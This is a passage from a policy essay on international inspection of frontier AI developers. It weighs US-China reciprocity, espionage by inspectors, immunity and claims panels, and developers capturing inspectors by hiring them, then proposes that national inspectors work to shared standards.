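Reciprocity does little to stop a government that has decided to race from expelling inspectors, because that government no longer cares much about inspecting its rival. Unequal progress also weakens the exchange. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so Chinese inspectors in San Francisco would see techniques their own companies lacked, while American inspectors in Shenzhen would mainly gain reassurance. Washington would have to value that reassurance highly to accept the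 exchange. Countries without frontier developers would gain nothing from mutual access, and Stauffacher argues that they will accept binding rules only in return for real help in obtaining and using AI.

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should make major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

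These agreements give nobody a right of entry, but they resemble the early steps that Scher and colleagues imagine. In their scenario, the two countries would next give each other advance notice of large training runs and disclose where their data centres are. An advance-notice rule would be an easy way to test reciprocity, because each government could compare the other's declarations with its own intelligence before admitting any inspectors.

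### Spies, immune staff, captured inspectors and voters

The most concrete objection is espionage. A foreign inspector might work for an intelligence service, and a reading room cannot stop an inspector from remembering a training method. The proposal by Scher and colleagues makes the problem worse by having the United States and China supply auditors directly. An international inspectorate could recruit from other countries, limit what leaves the building and let the host reject a few candidates without giving reasons. AI Frontiers replies that rivals can steal the secrets anyway. Even if that is largely true, an official inspector would make the theft easier. Governments should expect some leakage and accept inspection only if they think an unchecked rival is the greater danger.

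The complaint about mistakes by immune staff is fairer, since CICIG left people without a remedy. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) explains that partners on the International Space Station waive claims against one another. A similar waiver between governments would keep accidents from becoming diplomatic disputes, but it should not cover companies. Developers and employees need a claims panel that can order corrections and pay compensation from the inspectorate's budget. Inspectors could then keep their immunity from hostile prosecutors while injured people still had a remedy.

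Developers could also capture the inspectorate less visibly, by hiring its inspectors. They can offer several times an international salary, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the chemical weapons organisation's seven-year limit on employment already drives away experienced staff. An AI inspectorate should offer longer careers and pay departing inspectors for a year or two, during which they could not join a developer they had inspected. Rotating inspectors among companies would also help. Higher pay would cost member states little compared with one frontier training run.

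Defenders of democratic control can fairly object that voters could not remove inspectors they never elected. Part of the answer is that inspectors would only look and report, while elected governments would decide what to do. Congress would also have approved their presence and could end it after due notice. The objection is stronger against the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in which amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees. An American president and a Chinese leader could amend it without a Senate vote, and other members would have no vote. A host agreement should require new legislative approval for any change that widens the inspectors' powers.

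### National inspectors working to shared standards

A state could avoid most of these objections by using its own inspectors under rules agreed with other states. Stauffacher proposes common methods for testing models, standard forms for reporting incidents, and mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's assessments. Civil aviation offers a precedent. A state that departs from the international standards must notify the UN's aviation agency, and Völkerrechtsblog credits this modest duty with creating a culture of compliance. The duty works partly because other governments can see who has deviated.

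American law may be moving towards its own form of outside inspection. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act would have experts outside the laboratories judge whether companies' safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Its supporters hope this will create an independent profession of AI auditors. Such a profession would provide many of the people an inspectorate needs, but auditors chosen and paid by developers would have a reason to be lenient.

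National inspection is cheaper, keeps secrets within the country and raises few constitutional difficulties. It would probably be enough among allies that already share intelligence. It would not solve the original problem between Washington and Beijing, because the government that employs the inspectors might have ordered the forbidden run. Each government could give its rival a veto over candidates for inspector, as foreign experts have over candidates in Ukraine, but the rival would still depend on reports by people who answer to the other side.

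Governments could adopt the two approaches in sequence. Völkerrechtsblog recommends a framework convention that sets out general duties, with protocols that add stronger ones as governments agree to them. National inspectors could start work under the convention, using the same forms and thresholds everywhere. A later protocol could let foreign inspectors repeat a random sample of their checks. If the results matched for several years, governments would have reason to trust the national offices and could keep foreign visits rare. If the results did not match, the foreign inspectors would already be in the country with visas and accounts, and no one could lawfully send them home for twelve months.
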